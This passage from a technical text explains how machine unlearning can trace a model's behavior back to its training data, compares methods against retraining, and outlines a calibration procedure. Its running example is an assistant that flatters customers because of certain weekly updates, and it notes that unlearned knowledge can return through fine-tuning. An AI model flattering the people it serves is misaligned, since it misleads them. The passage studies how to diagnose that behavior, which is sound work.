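Swapping $y$ and $z$ doesn't change the middle expression. The approximation gets worse with each step, so UnTrac-Inv uses few steps and large batches.

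The table applies both directions to the one-weight run, with the number 6 as the test example and a single step of size 0.5.

| Batch | Change in test loss when a replay omits the batch | Change in test loss after unlearning the batch | Change in the batch's loss after unlearning the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (first) | 1.97 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 8 (second) | 7.59 | 7.04 | 5.41 |
| 0 (third) | −2.03 | −2.46 | −3.59 |

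Both directions rank the batches correctly but greatly underestimate the effect of the 4. The final weight of 3.75 is already close to 4, so that batch's gradient is small, even though training on it helped bring the weight there. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that someone who has only the final model can measure how sensitive it is to an example now, but cannot go back to find out what that example contributed.

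### How well UnTrac matches retraining

Isonuma and Titov compared both methods with models retrained without each dataset. The retrained models took as many steps as the original, using more data from the other datasets, so the comparison is closer to replacing a dataset than to removing it and leaving its slots empty.

Isonuma and Titov first fine-tuned T5-XL, a model with three billion weights, on four sets of 256 questions each. Two sets had the same task as the test, and two had an unrelated one. One set in each pair used the test's answer format, such as digits instead of words. They worried that unlearning an unrelated task would damage the answer format and lower test performance for the wrong reason. The table shows one version of the experiment, with scores rescaled to make the methods comparable.

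| Training set | Retraining | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| Same task, different format | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Unrelated task, same format | −1.06 | −0.57 | −1.10 |
| Unrelated task, different format | −0.89 | −1.21 | −0.89 |

Both methods ranked the relevant sets above the unrelated ones, but UnTrac erred in the way Isonuma and Titov had feared. In both versions of the experiment, it overrated the unrelated set with the matching format and underrated the relevant set with a different format.

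They also trained a language model with 125 million weights on eight text collections of equal size. They estimated how much each collection contributed to toxic, biased and false text, and correlated the estimates with the results of retraining.

| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
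| Influence function (Arnoldi version) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Eight collections is a small sample for a correlation, and the results depended on the settings. When the collections differed in size, UnTrac-Inv's correlation for biased text dropped from 0.81 to 0.28. Isonuma and Titov chose the settings partly using the toxic-text results. On that text, replacing Adam with plain gradient ascent would have changed UnTrac's correlation from 0.42 to −0.15. An operator with no retrained models to compare against could easily choose the wrong optimizer and not notice.

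### Versions for image generators

Researchers have compared unlearning with retraining most thoroughly for diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove random noise from pictures. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, used the inverse test. They made a model unlearn one of its own generated images, then ranked the training photographs by how much their loss had risen. To protect the rest of what the model had learned, they changed the ascent step to

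$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

where $\hat z$ is the generated image with its caption, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $N$ is the number of training photographs. $F$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the training loss depends on each weight, so the weights that matter most for other images move least. They also updated only a small part of the network, which connects the caption to the picture.

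For each of 110 generated images, they removed the highest-ranked photographs from a set of about 118,000 and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives the resulting rise in the loss on the generated image, in thousandths.

| How they chose the photographs | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain gradient ascent, ten steps | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
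| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Gradient comparison (D-TRAK) | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Inverse unlearning with protection | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Plain ascent chose photographs no better than chance. The protected version did best, but only barely better than D-TRAK, whose choices changed the pixels of the regenerated image more. The random removals, which serve as a control, raised the loss by 3.5 however many photographs were removed, so well over half of the 5.6 in the last row did not depend on which photographs the method picked.

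Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, added a stopping point. They train on the ordinary data while unlearning the generated image, and stop when the loss on that image reaches 95% of an untrained network's loss. They also measure both models' losses with the same random noise, because the loss varies greatly with the noise. They report that this beat earlier methods by a large margin on three datasets. They note that the inverse test does not prove that a training image caused the output, although earlier experiments found its results correlated with those of unlearning the training image. The stopping point is also arbitrary as a counterfactual, since a model trained without the influential images would still do better than an untrained network.

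In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) unlearn the training data itself, one group at a time, without gradient ascent. A model trained without a certain artistic style would use the styles it was trained on instead. So they train the model to respond to a description of the forgotten style as the original model responds to the same scene in a similar remaining style. A second loss term discourages changes to its other predictions. The group's score is how much unlearning it reduces a lower bound on the log-probability of the generated image.

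They tested unlearning on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, which they also retrained without each class in turn. For 2,048 generated images, unlearning and retraining agreed on the most influential class 72.7% of the time. Choosing the class whose photographs looked most similar to the image agreed with retraining 66.2% of the time. Unlearning took two hours in total, and retraining took 208. Using a different forgetting rule lowered unlearning's agreement with retraining to 61.9%, a larger drop than replacing unlearning with the similarity comparison.

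Artistic styles were harder. For 16 styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, agreement was 45.6%, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. The inverse test of Wang and colleagues agreed only 4.7% of the time, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing. Murata and colleagues also found low correlations across the full rankings, 0.27 for classes and 0.24 for styles. Their method can help choose which group to replay first, but it is little help in ordering the rest.

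In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) avoid approximate unlearning by training several models on overlapping parts of the data and averaging their predictions. To remove some data, they drop the models that trained on it. In their test, each of seven handwritten digits was in the training data of three of the seven models. Dropping the models trained on the digit in a generated image changed which digit appeared 93% of the time. Dropping the models trained on a different digit changed it 43% of the time, perhaps partly because an average of four models differs from an average of seven. The 93% therefore can't all be attributed to the removed data.

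### Suppressing a behavior and removing data's influence

Even a perfect unlearning method can be the wrong one for attribution. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals that usually share one name. Untraining undoes the effect of having trained on particular examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behavior that the examples represent, including what the model learned from other examples of it. If $S$ is the set of given examples and $S_{\text{all}}$ contains every example of the behavior in the training data $D$, the two goals are to match

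$$\theta(D\setminus S)\ \text{ for untraining},\qquad \theta(D\setminus S_{\text{all}})\ \text{ for unlearning.}$$

Attribution requires untraining. Suppose week 31 contained 200 flattering conversations and the other weeks contained thousands. A model trained without those 200 would still flatter, so correct untraining would barely change the assistant. Successful unlearning from the same 200 examples would eliminate the flattery. Developers who want a safer model need unlearning, but it would mislead an investigator into concluding that the flattery depended on those 200 conversations.

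A method may also merely suppress a behavior, so the model stops showing it under ordinary prompts but its weights still contain what it learned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts most gradient-based methods in this category.

Unlearning can lead the operator to blame an update that did not cause the flattery. Gradient ascent on week 31 makes agreeable replies less likely in general, so it could remove flattery that the assistant learned in week 12. Triantafillou and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which a model that had unlearned instructions for theft could also lose instructions for making a bomb, which were not among the examples to forget.

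Incomplete unlearning can also lead the operator to rule out an update that was responsible. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding by other researchers that, after gradient ascent, models stopped producing the forgotten text but still gave paraphrases that contained the same knowledge. If the assistant stops repeating the flattering sentences from week 31 but flatters customers in other words, the measured rate may hardly fall, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the update had no effect.

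A behavior can also survive unlearning correctly, for instance when either of two weeks of training data is enough to produce it and only one is unlearned. The unlearned model alone is not enough to distinguish this from incomplete unlearning.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Several experiments have tested whether unlearned models could regain what they had lost. In a test with invented authors and a model of about three billion weights, the method from *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability. The next best method, PDU, scored 0.83. Both methods did worse after the unlearned models were fine-tuned on the forgotten data for a single pass. In *Less is More*, a 2026 paper on unlearning with little access to the original data, thirty passes of fine-tuning on a fifth of the forgotten data partly restored the behavior in a one-billion-weight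 model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal activations, which further training easily restores, and leave the minor directions largely as they were.

These experiments are weaker evidence of leftover influence than they may seem, because fine-tuning on the forgotten data would also teach that data to a model that had never seen it. A fair test is to fine-tune the unlearned model in the same way as a model retrained without the data. If the unlearned model regains the behavior faster than the retrained model learns it, some of the data's influence remained after unlearning. An operator with one exact replay can make this comparison.

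### When unlearning is worth trying

If an old update was not logged, unlearning may be the only practical way to test the deployed model. Outsiders can also download an open model and make it unlearn a dataset, even if its developer never published the training program or any earlier checkpoint.

With only the final model, Wei and colleagues recommend a gentler reference than gradient ascent. They train the model further on all the data and, separately, on all the data except the suspect example, then average the difference over many random orders $\xi$:

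$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(\theta^{+}(D\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big)-f\big(\theta^{+}(D,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^{+}$ denotes the weights after the further training. The second term must be subtracted because further training changes most models even when nothing is missing. For unlearning, placebo sets of conversations can serve as the control.

Unlearning is also useful for screening a long training history. One ascent pass over each of 52 weekly sets takes about as much compute as the year's training, whereas replaying the year without each week in turn takes 25.5 times as much. Sampling a tenth of each week's conversations would reduce the screening to the compute of about five weeks of training. The scores can be wrong in size as long as they rank the important weeks near the top often enough to guide which weeks the operator replays first.

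### Calibrating the test against exact replays

Whether the scores do this for a particular assistant is something the operator can measure. For a history of forty weekly updates with complete logs, the calibration could work as follows:

1. Choose the calibration weeks before computing any unlearning scores. One random week from each block of five gives eight weeks, early and late. Li and colleagues took the same precaution with the fifty removals in *LoRIF*, so their test was not limited to examples that their method ranked highly.
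2. Run an exact replay without each of the eight weeks and record the change in flattery. This takes about 156 weekly runs on average, compared with 780 for all forty weeks.
3. Measure each replayed model's loss on the week it did not train on. This shows how well a model without that week should predict it, and so gives gradient ascent a sensible place to stop. For weeks without a replay, use the average rise in loss across the calibration weeks.
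4. Choose the optimizer, step size and stopping point using seven of the weeks, then predict the effect of the eighth. Repeat this with each week held out in turn, so that no week helps to choose the settings that predict it.
5. Unlearn random sets of conversations of the same size as placebos, and give every unlearned model some unrelated questions. Discard any setting that damages the answers to those questions or lowers flattery just as much for the placebos.
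6. Compare the eight predictions with the replays. With so few weeks, a rank correlation below about 0.74 is not distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. Check the early weeks separately, because later training has had more time to change their effects.
7. If the predictions hold up, score all forty weeks and replay the highest-ranked ones that have no replay yet.

The operator should count missed weeks separately from false alarms. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary replay, but a harmful week with a low score may never be replayed. Replaying a few low-scoring weeks as well gives some idea of how often this happens.

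The calibration applies only to one assistant, one measure of flattery and the removal of whole weeks. Scoring single conversations would need a new set of replays, because unlearning a few examples can fail in different ways from unlearning thousands. If the predictions are poor, the operator still has exact results for eight of the forty weeks.
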